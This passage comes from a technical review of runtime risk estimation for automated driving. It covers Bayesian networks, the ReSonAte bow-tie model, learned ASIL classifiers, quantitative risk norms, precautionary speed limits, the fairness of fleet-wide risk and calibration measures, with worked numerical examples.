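Reich and Wellstein present the CARLA case as an example of how to use the component, so it is not evidence that the probabilities are accurate. The probabilities can only be as accurate as the tables they are calculated from. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, one for each combination of causes, and many of these combinations hardly ever occur in recorded traffic. Experts then have to estimate the missing values or simplify the network.

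Schneider and colleagues list several extensions, including a method for learning the networks from data and a version for a smart logistics system that links the runtime model to the design-time safety analysis. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) passes SINADRA's probabilities to a controller that limits the chance of violating its safety constraints. An emergency braking assistant takes over if a violation occurs.

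Other Bayesian networks rely more on motion. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) predicts when vehicles will cut in, using their positions, sideways speeds, distances and time to collision. A dynamic network links each moment to the one before, so evidence can accumulate. Patel describes an earlier dynamic network that combines the risk from nearby vehicles with the collision risk of the whole stretch of motorway. Its simulated data contained 7,800 conflicts and 23,400 other cases, so one case in four was a conflict. Conflicts are much rarer in real traffic, and a model that used this share as the real rate would greatly overestimate the risk.

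### Bow-tie diagrams and ReSonAte

A bow-tie diagram shows how a common event can grow into an accident. Lines lead from threats on the left to a "top event" in the middle, the point at which the system loses control of the hazard, and from there to the consequences on the right. Barriers along the lines can stop the sequence.

Engineers usually draw these diagrams at design time. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, use them to calculate a collision rate during operation. For one threat with two barriers, the rate is

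R = T · q₁ · q₂

where T is how often the threat occurs, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each barrier fails. All three can depend on the weather, on detected faults and on the output of monitors. If several threats can cause the same top event, their contributions are added.

Hartsell and colleagues tested a simulated car for which the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in its path. The first barrier is a neural network that steers the car and sets its speed from camera images. If it fails, the car approaches an obstruction too fast, which is the top event. The second barrier is automatic emergency braking, which uses radar. The table gives a worked example of one chain with assumed numbers.

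| | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or stationary vehicles ahead | 10 per hour | 10 per hour |
| Neural network fails to slow the car | 1% | 4% |
| Unsafe approaches | 0.1 per hour | 0.4 per hour |
| Emergency braking fails | 5% | 20% |
| Collisions | 0.005 per hour | 0.08 per hour |

Each barrier fails four times as often in the rain, so the collision rate is 16 times as high, rising from one collision in 200 hours to one in 12.5 hours. The system calculates the chance of a collision over a period t as 1 − exp(−Rt), where R is the collision rate, which gives 1.3% for ten minutes of heavy rain.

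Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barrier probabilities by simulating one threat at a time and counting failures. They used 300 simulations for the neural network's response to vehicles. If a barrier fails k times in n trials, they estimate its failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Five failures in 20 trials with a blurred camera would give an estimate of 27%. No failures in 300 trials would still give 0.33%, so an estimate as low as one in 10,000 requires about 10,000 trials without a failure.

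The neural network's reliability depends on seven monitor readings. Six show whether each of the three cameras is blurred or blocked, and the seventh shows how unusual the images are compared with the training data. Simulating every combination would take too many runs, so Hartsell and colleagues estimated the effect of each reading separately. They then combined n readings with a formula that treats them as independent:

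P(success | all readings) = P(success | reading 1) · … · P(success | reading n) / P(success)ⁿ⁻¹

This shortcut can produce probabilities above 100%. If the barrier succeeds 90% of the time overall, and 95% of the time when any given reading is favourable, seven favourable readings give a success probability of 131%. Capping it at 100% would imply that the barrier never fails, so the calculated collision rate would be zero.

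### When two barriers share a cause of failure

Hartsell and colleagues state that their multiplication assumes barriers have no common failure modes. Suppose instead that the neural network and the emergency braking run on the same processor, which freezes 0.5% of the time and disables both. In clear weather, the two barriers still fail 1% and 5% of the time overall, but they now fail together at least 0.5% of the time.

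| Assumption | Both barriers fail | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.05% | 0.005 per hour |
| Shared processor | 0.52% | 0.052 per hour |

The true rate is about ten times the calculated one, or one collision every 19 hours instead of every 200. Improving the radar would hardly help, because nearly all the double failures come from the processor.

The formula works again if a monitor detects the freeze, because the system then sets both failure probabilities to 100% while the processor is frozen and uses the lower, independent probabilities the rest of the time. Shared causes distort the result only when no monitor observes them.

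ReSonAte's equations can also fail to account for a shared cause when the current state is uncertain. They average the rate of the top event and the failure probability of the later barrier separately over the possible states, then multiply the two averages. This causes the same error as multiplying average hazard and avoidance probabilities. If clear weather and heavy rain are equally likely in the example, the result is 0.031 collisions per hour instead of 0.0425. The error does not arise in the published tests because Hartsell and colleagues assume that the weather is known exactly.

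A Bayesian network can represent the processor as one node with arrows to both barriers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends such networks for this reason. In one of its examples, the quality of vehicle tracking and the injury in a collision depend on each other, so the overall risk is higher than separate estimates would indicate. Engineers still have to identify a shared cause before they can include it in the network.

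### ReSonAte's estimates against simulated crashes

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte in 46 CARLA scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They also brightened, blurred or partly blocked the camera images. Across 608 runs, the car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute.

Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's changing estimates with a fixed rate of 0.829, using the log-likelihood, a score that is higher when a model gave more probability to what actually happened. ReSonAte scored −709.8 and the fixed rate −740.7. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 26 trillion. The advantage per run is modest, though. Over the 608 runs, ReSonAte gave each outcome on average about 5% more probability than the fixed rate did.

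The comparison favoured the fixed rate, because Hartsell and colleagues calculated that rate from the same collisions it was used to predict. However, many of the runs shared a scene, and a few of the 46 scenes seem to have also supplied data for the barrier probabilities. The result is good evidence that ReSonAte could distinguish more dangerous conditions from less dangerous ones in this simulation.

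ReSonAte overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision per minute, but its lower estimates were closer to the observed numbers. The overestimation matters little in practice, because a car should already have stopped when its predicted risk is that high. A road-ready car would have to crash many thousands of times less often than this prototype, and the test provides no evidence of how accurate the estimates are at such low rates. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that their prototypes crash relatively often, and that a more refined system would need simulations aimed at rare combinations of faults and conditions.

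Each risk calculation took only 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supply its inputs were much slower. They lengthened the car's processing cycle from 0.024 s to 0.217 s, so at 50 km/h the car would travel 3 m per cycle instead of 0.3 m. The added delay could make a collision more likely.

Hartsell and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. When one thruster fell to 60% efficiency, the estimated collision probability rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. The researchers had not yet checked these figures against a large number of runs, and they left live estimates of severity and confidence bounds on the risk to future work.

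### Confidence in perception under current conditions

Later work has also used hazard analysis to build runtime models, including for the machine-learned perception that many barriers depend on. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, estimate how reliable a car's object detector is under current conditions. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

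Engineers start with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to work. For each hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, they list the events that could lead to it and the measurable conditions that affect those events. Fog, for example, is divided into five grades, the worst being visibility below 60 m. They arrange the events in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can cause the hazard, and convert the tree into a Bayesian network. Experts fill in the network's first probability tables, and simulations can refine them.

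The network also takes in evidence about the detector itself:

- Data completeness depends on how often relevant scenarios appear in the training data.
- Model uncertainty comes from running the detector several times with different parts of its neural network randomly switched off. If the results vary widely, the uncertainty is high.
- Testing adequacy reflects how well the detector performed in tests and how suitable the test data were.

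During a drive, the system feeds the observed weather, road type and speed into the network, which returns a confidence score. In fog, the score can fall even if the detector's own output still looks certain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in CARLA with changing weather, but did not measure whether the detector missed fewer pedestrians when the score was high. The score is not a collision probability, which would also depend on how often pedestrians appear and whether the car could stop.

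They also use decision trees to learn the boundaries of the operational design domain from simulations. An engineer needs to check the rules they print, because two of them conflict. Under the same lighting, fog and sun-angle conditions, one rule puts all speeds above 43.8 km/h outside the domain, while another allows speeds above 56.6 km/h if rainfall is no more than 1.84 cm an hour.

### Rating the ISO 26262 classes during a drive

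Another approach keeps the severity, exposure and controllability classes of ISO 26262 but updates them during the drive. *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) replaces expert judgement with fixed rules that a computer can apply to live measurements. For example, a collision with a pedestrian walking towards the car at 5 km/h is rated severity class S1 if the car is travelling below 11 km/h, S2 between 11 and 16 km/h, and S3 above that. The system looks up the resulting integrity level (ASIL) and changes how the car drives if the level is too high.

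In the worked example, a car's radar detects water spray as a vehicle, which could make the car brake unnecessarily at 0.8 g. The car is travelling at 72 km/h, with one car 40 m ahead and another 20 m behind, both at the same speed. The rules rate severity as S3, exposure as E4 and controllability as C3, which gives ASIL D. If the car speeds up and pulls away from the one behind, the ratings fall to S2, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL B.

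Speeding up also brings the car closer to the one ahead. If it drives 10 km/h faster, it closes the 40 m gap in about 14 s. Khastgir and colleagues say that the system must weigh the two hazards against each other. A single letter grade is too coarse for that because it does not show how much each hazard changes with every extra km/h. They worked the example through on paper and did not test it in a vehicle.

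A live rating could help decide where the car may operate, though it cannot serve the usual purpose of an ASIL because engineers cannot redevelop the braking software during a drive. For example, a function developed to ASIL B could switch itself off in situations rated C or D. According to Khastgir and colleagues, the component that detects the hazard would itself need to meet ASIL D, which is demanding for software that must recognise spray.

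Exposure is also hard to interpret at runtime, because a car that is already driving through spray is certainly exposed to it. In the worked example, exposure stays at E4, so only severity and controllability affect the result.

### Learned classifiers and LADRI

Patel's dissertation also fixes exposure at E4 and trains a machine-learning model, LADRI, to predict the severity and controllability classes. The data come from a simulated motorway car with adaptive cruise control. The full model takes eight inputs, including time to collision, stopping distance, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash and the car's kinetic energy.

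Patel calculates the training labels from three of the model's own inputs, using thresholds chosen by trial and error in simulation. The labels don't come from crashes, injuries or experiments with drivers.

| Class | Time to collision | Minimum distance to avoid a crash | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 s or more | 30 m or more | 1 m/s² or less |
| 1 | 10–15 s | 20–30 m | 1–3 m/s² |
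| 2 | 5–10 s | 10–20 m | 3–5 m/s² |
| 3 | under 5 s | under 10 m | over 5 m/s² |

The severity label is the worse of the classes for time to collision and minimum distance. The controllability label is the worse of the classes for required deceleration and minimum distance.

One of Patel's best models, which combines many small decision trees, predicted severity with 99.92% accuracy and controllability with 99.89%. A neural network reached only 91.0% and 86.9%. These figures measure how well the models learned the table, which a few lines of code could apply without error. If accuracy falls below 99%, Patel's procedure lets engineers adjust the thresholds as well as the model, which can improve the score without making the ratings more realistic.

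The labels are questionable as measures of risk. Severity does not depend on impact speed or injury. A car that is 8 m behind another and closing at 2 m/s has a time to collision of 4 s, so it is rated S3, the class for life-threatening and fatal injuries, even though the impact would be at about 7 km/h. The controllability thresholds are the same for every road surface. In Patel's simulation of a slippery road, the friction coefficient is 0.3, which limits braking to about 2.9 m/s². A car that needs to brake at 3 m/s² to avoid a crash could not stop in time, but the deceleration threshold still puts it in C1, "simply controllable".

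Patel's formula for the minimum distance also conflicts with the thresholds applied to it. The formula gives the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is the gap a car needs, so it increases with speed. The thresholds treat a larger value as safer, as if it were the gap the car has. With Patel's parameters, a car following another at a steady 20 m/s needs 78 m and is rated S0, while at 5 m/s it needs only 16 m and is rated S2. Taken literally, the rule rates slower driving as more severe, whatever the actual gap.

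Patel also tested the model in new simulated scenarios with unintended acceleration, emergency braking by the car ahead, and vehicles entering and leaving the lane. The predictions mostly matched the labels, with brief disagreements during emergency braking. This is evidence that the model can apply what it learned to new scenarios, but the test did not check whether the ratings match the real danger, because the labels came from the same thresholds.

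*LADRI*, an earlier short paper by Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024), contrasts its approach, which learns from sensor data, with SINADRA, which uses Bayesian networks. It concedes that neural networks don't explain their predictions. With a Bayesian network, an engineer can trace a high risk back to a waiting pedestrian or a wet road. A learned classifier could still be worthwhile if its training labels were based on the outcomes of simulated encounters, such as whether the cars collided and at what speed. It might then find dangerous combinations that experts had left out of their tables.

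### Supervisory risk control at sea

In *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Utne (2025) describes supervisory risk control, in which one or more risk models form part of the system that plans an autonomous vessel's or robot's mission or guides its movement. Utne identifies the choice of risk measure as a central difficulty. The measure has to represent the safety of the whole operation in a form the controller can use, for example to plan a path. It should cover both immediate and long-term risk and include the effect of uncertainty.

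Suppose an autonomous ship can take a six-hour route close to the coast or a ten-hour route farther out. It loses propulsion on average once in 10,000 hours, and the wind then pushes it towards the shore. Near the coast, the crew on shore have half an hour to restart the engine before the ship runs aground, and they fail in 60% of cases. Farther out, they have two hours and fail in 20% of cases.

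| Route | Duration | Grounding rate | Risk for the voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the coast | 6 hours | 0.00006 per hour | 0.00036 |
| Farther out | 10 hours | 0.00002 per hour | 0.0002 |

The calculation has the same form as a bow-tie chain, with the engine failure as the threat and the restart as the barrier. The outer route is safer even though the ship spends longer at sea. A risk measure covering only the next few minutes would be almost the same for both routes while the engine was running. If the engine then failed near the coast, it would be too late to choose the outer route.

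A ship also needs a short-term risk measure, because a low risk estimate for the whole voyage does not help it avoid a fishing boat crossing its bow. Utne adds that human supervisors need risk information to understand the situation. For the ship in the example, supervisors may find the time left to restart the engine more useful than a grounding rate of 0.00006 per hour.

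## Setting speed and choosing manoeuvres under a risk limit

To turn a risk estimate into a speed, the system needs a rule for how much risk it may take. In the van scene, suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind the van once in 100,000 passages, at a distance from the car spread evenly between 10 and 40 m. The road is wet, so the car brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, and it hits her if she steps out within its stopping distance. At 50 km/h, the car needs 31 m to stop. This covers 21 m of the 30 m range, so the car hits 70% of the pedestrians who step out. The last column applies Rosén and Sander's fatality curve to the resulting impact speeds.

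| Speed | Stopping distance | Share of pedestrians hit | Collisions per million passages | Deaths per billion passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 31.1 m | 70% | 7.0 | about 170 |
| 40 km/h | 21.0 m | 37% | 3.7 | about 34 |
| 30 km/h | 12.8 m | 9.5% | 0.95 | about 3 |

With a limit of one collision per million passages, the car can drive at no more than 30 km/h. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h reduces collisions by a factor of seven but deaths by a factor of almost 60, because the fastest possible impact falls from 47 to 17 km/h. With a limit of 50 deaths per billion passages instead, the car could drive at 40 km/h.

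### A price on risk or a limit

Under one kind of rule, the planner multiplies the collision probability by a weight, adds the result to the other quantities it minimises, such as travel time, and picks the plan with the lowest total. If the car holds its chosen speed for 50 m, passing the van takes 3.6 s at 50 km/h, 4.5 s at 40 km/h and 6 s at 30 km/h. The planner then chooses 50 km/h if engineers treat a collision as equivalent to less than about 75 hours of delay, 40 km/h if they set the figure between 75 and 154 hours, and 30 km/h if they set it higher.

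This rule always returns a plan, even when every option is dangerous. However, it doesn't require anyone to state an acceptable risk, and a large enough time saving can justify any risk.

A chance constraint sets a limit instead:

P(collision during the plan) ≤ δ

The planner discards every plan that exceeds the risk limit and picks the fastest or most comfortable of the rest. With δ at one in a million, it passes the van at 30 km/h. Unless engineers also include risk in the planner's objective, a plan scores no better for being safer than the limit requires, so the planner tends to choose plans with a risk close to the limit. A chance constraint can also rule out every plan, as may happen if the pedestrian is already in the road 15 m ahead. The system then needs a second rule, such as choosing the plan with the least expected harm.

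Planners often check a chance constraint on sampled futures. *Scenario-Optimization-Based Velocity Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jekl) does this with scenario optimisation to set a car's speed near pedestrians. In the basic form of scenario optimisation, the planner looks for the best plan that is safe in every sampled future. If speed is the only variable it chooses, showing with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below one in a million takes about three million independent samples, far too many to draw while driving.

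Neither rule includes a justification for its number. A third approach starts from an accident rate that society might accept and gives each situation a share of it. *Automated Driving Safety* takes its acceptance criterion for crossing pedestrians from accident statistics. It notes that even safe drivers do not drive as safely as possible, because they balance the risk of a hidden pedestrian against the flow of traffic. The aim is to make that balance explicit.

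### Stating actual and accepted risk

Existing standards leave the balance implicit. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that ISO 26262 prescribes measures for each integrity level without stating what risk is accepted or how much the measures reduce risk. This worked for driver assistance because the driver could overrule the system and human ability served as the reference. Automated driving has no such reference, and a 2022 EU regulation requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria themselves.

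The Risk Management Core is a design process with three activities, which engineers repeat until the actual risk falls below the accepted risk. In risk analysis, they identify hazards and estimate the risk in a catalogue of scenarios. In risk evaluation, they compare the result with the acceptance criteria. In risk treatment, they specify measures to bring the risk within those criteria. For every measure, they record how much it reduces the risk when it works and the probability that it works, called its integrity.

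The van scene shows why they need both figures. Driving at 50 km/h carries an initial risk of 7.0 collisions per million passages, and the accepted risk is 1.0. Slowing to 30 km/h reduces the risk to 0.95, which is enough. But if the function that slows the car fails in 2% of passages, the residual risk is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 7.0, or 1.07, which is above the accepted risk. To stay within it, the function may fail in at most 0.8% of passages.

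Salem and colleagues applied the process to specifying safe behaviour in one example scenario. They leave the accepted level itself to negotiation in society.

### The quantitative risk norm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a way to specify that accepted level. The norm divides harm into consequence classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. It can also include classes for events without injury, such as frightening a pedestrian by passing within 1 m at more than 10 km/h.

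Engineers then sort every possible incident into types, for example by who is involved and at what impact speed. The norm is met if

f₁ⱼ + f₂ⱼ + … + fₙⱼ < Fⱼ for every class j

where fₖⱼ is how often incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and Fⱼ is the maximum frequency for that class.

In an illustrative example from Warg and colleagues, collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h cause light injuries in 70% of cases and moderate injuries in 30%. If such collisions happen twice per million hours, they cause 1.4 light and 0.6 moderate injuries in that time. If the norm allows ten light injuries but only 0.5 moderate ones per million hours, the engineers have to make these collisions rarer, even though the car is far below the limit for light injuries.

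The method replaces the hazard analysis of ISO 26262. Warg and colleagues argue that nobody can list every dangerous situation for an automated car, but a list of incident types can be complete if it includes a type for everything else. They also object to treating exposure as fixed, because it depends on how the car drives. For example, brakes that can slow a car at only 4 m/s² on dry asphalt are a hazard for a driver who expects more, but an automated car that takes this limit into account can drive more slowly so that it seldom needs to brake harder.

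*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) gives example limits for collisions with pedestrians, based on Swedish injury data and an estimate of total hours driven.

| Impact speed | Shortest acceptable mean time between collisions |
|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million hours |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million hours |
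| 30–40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

### From a rate per hour to a speed

To apply the norm to a particular road, engineers need to know how often pedestrians get in the way there. Krook and colleagues assume that this happens once in 10,000 hours on urban roads with a 70 km/h limit. In their example, a car driving at 60 km/h on such a road would hit 5% of these pedestrians at 10–20 km/h. That makes one collision in 200,000 hours, five times as many as the norm allows, so the car has to either drive more slowly or reduce the share of pedestrians it hits at 10–20 km/h to 1%.

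The 1% limit is a chance constraint derived from an accident rate, and it gets stricter where pedestrians are more common. On urban roads with a 30 km/h limit, Krook and colleagues assume one such encounter every 100 hours, so the same norm allows an impact at 10–20 km/h in only 0.01% of encounters.

The norm is also stricter than the limit of one collision per million passages in the van scene. If the car passes 20 such vans an hour at 30 km/h, it hits a pedestrian at an impact speed of 10–20 km/h about once in 80,000 hours, but the norm allows at most one such collision in a million hours. To meet the norm, the car would have to slow to about 27 km/h. Even then, collisions near the vans would take up nearly all of the allowance for that impact speed, leaving almost none for crossings and junctions.

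Krook and colleagues also divide the permitted probability among the car's components. They first prove that no collision happens if perception, planning and braking all meet their specifications. If the permitted probability is 1%, the three components together may break their specifications in at most 1% of encounters. Engineers can then test much of the perception on recorded data instead of testing the whole car. The proof also assumes a top speed for pedestrians, and the 1% does not cover pedestrians who exceed it.

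### Precautionary safety step by step

The calculation for the 70 km/h road comes from the first version of precautionary safety, published in 2021, which sets a top speed for each type of road. The aim is for the car to allow for what might happen as well as what its sensors detect. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, move the comparison with the norm into the drive itself:

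1. The system describes the present scene and its own capabilities, including how well it can see and brake. Statistical models add how often adverse events happen in such scenes, for example a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden area.
2. It takes a trial speed and a trial evasive response, such as braking at a certain strength.
3. For each adverse event, it works out the probability of each consequence, given that speed and response. This includes how other road users are likely to react.
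4. It multiplies these probabilities by the rates of the events, adds up the results for each consequence and compares the totals with the norm.
5. If any total is too high, it changes the speed or the response and repeats the calculation until both settle. The result is a new speed limit for the planner.

In symbols, the fourth step requires for every consequence k that

Σ λ(E | S) · P(k | E, S, B) ≤ Fₖ

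where the sum runs over the adverse events E, S is the scene including the car's speed, B is the evasive response, λ is the rate of the event and Fₖ is the limit for that consequence. The rate corresponds to exposure, the conditional probability covers controllability, and the separate limits take care of severity.

The system can use the result as a check that accepts or rejects finished plans, or build it into the planner's optimisation. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren expect the check to need less computing and the optimisation to come closer to the best possible driving. Either way, the car needs a fast approximate model of the consequence probabilities, and they say how to design one is an open question. They also say the method does not yet cover every kind of accident and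 has not been shown to scale to a complete driving system.

Severe injuries are rare even in simulation, so estimating their probability by plain random sampling takes many simulations. In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) estimated injury probabilities for a deliberately weakened cruise control when other cars cut in. They got results comparable to those of random sampling with less than a thousandth of the simulations. That could make it practical to calculate injury probabilities in advance for many speeds and scenes.

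### The jaywalker and the car behind

When a pedestrian steps out, hard braking protects her but endangers the people in a car following closely. Gyllenhammar and colleagues examined this conflict in a case study with one adverse event (a jaywalking pedestrian) and two possible accidents (a collision with her and a rear-end collision). How hard the car brakes affects the highest speed at which it can meet the norm. With no vehicle behind it, the car may brake harder and so avoids jaywalkers more effectively.

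The size of the effect depends on the gap. Suppose the car approaches the parked van on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s². With nobody behind, it can drive at 39 km/h and stay within one pedestrian collision per million passages. Now suppose another car follows 10 m behind at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.2 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| | Speed | Hardest braking without a rear-end collision | Pedestrian collisions per million passages |
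|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody behind | 39 km/h | 8 m/s² | 0.9 |
| Car 10 m behind, same speed | 39 km/h | 4.6 m/s² | 2.7 |
| Car 10 m behind, lower speed | 33 km/h | 5.2 m/s² | 0.9 |

Slowing down in advance helps both the pedestrian and the people in the car behind. At 33 km/h, the car can meet the pedestrian limit while braking gently enough for the driver behind to stop. This example allows no rear-end collisions. A risk norm would allow a few, especially minor ones, so the permitted speed would be between 33 and 39 km/h. The norm also counts injuries in the following car even though its driver was too close, whereas the legal-safety guarantee of set-based verification covers only accidents that the automated car causes.

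*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other acceptance criteria, such as limits on injury and fatality rates. In the paper's simulations of the same two accidents, setting limits for several levels of injury improved safety. The case study shows that the calculation works and that the conflict matters for the choice of speed. However, the method's own developers, most of them at the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, carried out the study, and simulations can't establish whether real pedestrians step out as often as in the model.

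### Setting limits with little data

A car that relies on a rate of one pedestrian in 100,000 passages needs evidence for that rate. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022) uses statistical confidence limits instead of best estimates for how often the event happens and how often perception fails. These limits are wide when there is little data, so the car is initially restricted to low speeds. Its permitted speed can rise as the fleet collects more data.

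Suppose a fleet has passed vans 30,000 times on wet roads without anybody stepping out. With 95% confidence, pedestrians step out in at most one in 10,000 passages, and a car limited to one collision per million passages may drive at 26 km/h. After 300,000 such passages, the bound falls to one in 100,000, but the permitted speed rises by only 4 km/h, to 30 km/h. In this example nobody steps out closer than 10 m, so a car that can stop within 10 m meets the limit however often pedestrians step out.

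After three million such passages, the bound is one in a million and the collision limit no longer restricts the speed, because the car could hit every pedestrian who steps out and still meet the limit. A norm with separate classes prevents this because its limits for fast impacts are much lower.

Gyllenhammar (2025), in *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, concludes that a car using the method would take only decisions known to fulfil the norm, even with limited data. This conclusion holds only if the models of events and interactions are right. A confidence limit covers only chance variation in the data, so it would not account for a playground that opened after the data were collected.

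### Limits per moment, per trip and per fleet

How strict a collision-probability limit is depends on the period it covers. A planner that checks the risk ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it accepts a collision probability of one in a million at each check, and the risks at different checks are independent, the car may have up to a 3.5% chance of colliding in every hour of driving. Krook and colleagues' example norm allows even the mildest pedestrian collision only once in 100,000 hours.

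A limit per trip avoids this problem but lets the car take its allowed risk unevenly. After an hour on an empty motorway, it would have most of the allowance left and could use it up on the last street before its destination. A limit per hour has a different flaw, because a car can halve its accident rate by waiting at the kerb for half its operating time, which makes no one safer.

Across a fleet, even a small probability of collision leads to regular collisions. If 10,000 cars each pass 100 such vans a day, they make a million passages. At 30 km/h, the limit of one collision per million passages means roughly one injured pedestrian a day, or about 350 a year. At 50 km/h there would be seven a day. A regulator who finds one in a million reassuring may find the limit less acceptable when it is expressed as a yearly total for the fleet.

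### Who bears the risk

A fleet can meet its average limit while exposing some people to far more risk than others. Suppose 99% of van passages are on quiet streets, where a pedestrian steps out once in a million passages, and 1% are outside schools, where it happens once in 50,000. If the cars drive at 50 km/h everywhere, they have 0.8 collisions per million passages on average, which is within the limit of one, but the rate outside schools is 14 per million. If the limit applied to each street separately, the cars would have to slow to 28 km/h outside schools.

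In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that lowering total risk is necessary but not enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also cite a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk than before, even if the total falls. Warg and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own norm, engineers who find children harder to avoid than adults could assign all the permitted deaths to collisions with children and still meet every limit.

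An average can also hide a poor driving function. Koopman and Widen describe cars that are safer than the older cars around them because they have emergency braking, but more dangerous with the automation on than when driven by hand. They cite an analysis estimating that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

Defenders of overall targets reply that withholding a system that would save lives on balance also leads to deaths. This is a serious objection, but it concerns whether to release a fleet. A car that can estimate the risk on each street can keep to a separate limit for each one as well as a total for the fleet. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren say that precautionary safety can include such limits for specific situations.

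Trading one person's risk against another's is harder to settle. Salem and colleagues cite Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which in 2017 prohibited offsetting victims against one another in unavoidable accidents. Choosing how hard to brake by weighing the jaywalker's risk against that of the people behind comes close to such offsetting. Precautionary safety reduces the conflict by slowing the car before anyone is in danger, but it still fixes in advance how hard the car will brake and therefore who bears more of the remaining risk.

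Limits per street can still leave people at high risk if they step out where hardly anyone does. On a deserted industrial estate, a limit of one collision per million passages may allow 50 km/h, and a worker who steps out from behind a van on a wet day then has a 70% chance of being hit. A further rule could cap that chance at 10% for anyone who steps out. The car could then pass vans at 39 km/h on dry roads but only 30 km/h on wet ones, however empty the street. A better estimate of its braking ability could still allow the car to drive faster, but an estimate that pedestrians are rare no longer could.

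## Comparing predicted risk with what happens

A risk limit works only if the estimates compared with it are accurate. If a car estimates a one-in-a-million chance of collision for passages where collisions happen once in 100,000, the fleet will have ten times as many collisions as its makers accepted. To find such errors, engineers record each prediction and its outcome, and compare the two over many cases.

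### Calibration and discrimination

An estimator is calibrated if events it gives a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. It discriminates well if it assigns higher risk to dangerous situations than to harmless ones. An estimator can have either property without the other.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard 10,000 times. It bumps into somebody on 50 of 1,000 wet crossings and on 9 of 9,000 dry ones. An estimator that gives every crossing a 0.59% risk is calibrated, because 59 of 10,000 crossings end in a collision, but it does not distinguish wet crossings from dry ones. An estimator that gives wet crossings 50% and dry ones 1% ranks them correctly, but both figures are ten times too high.

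A planner can choose the less dangerous of two plans if its risk estimates rank them correctly. The estimates must also be calibrated if the planner compares risk with a limit or weighs it against travel time.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen collision case received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen harmless case, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect ranking. Multiplying every estimate by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC is not evidence that the estimates are calibrated.

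### Reliability diagrams and scores

A reliability diagram shows calibration. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0–1% and 1–2%, and plots the observed share of collisions in each bin against the average prediction. For a calibrated estimator, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points above it mean that collisions happened more often than predicted. Bins with few predictions are unreliable because collisions are rare and may be missing from them by chance.

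The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |f_b − P̄_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number, f_b is the share that ended in a collision, and P̄_b is the average prediction.

Scoring rules need no bins. The two most common are the Brier score and log loss:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

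where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 if the collision happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better for both. Both are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. They reward calibration and discrimination together, as the robot in the yard shows:

| Estimates (wet / dry) | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59% / 0.59% | 0.50 | 0.0059 | 0.036 |
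| 5% / 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.0056 | 0.027 |
| 50% / 1% | 0.88 | 0.0260 | 0.082 |

The second estimator has the best Brier score and log loss of the three. Its Brier score is only 4% lower than that of the estimator that ignores the weather, but its log loss is 25% lower.

### Why rare events defeat the Brier score

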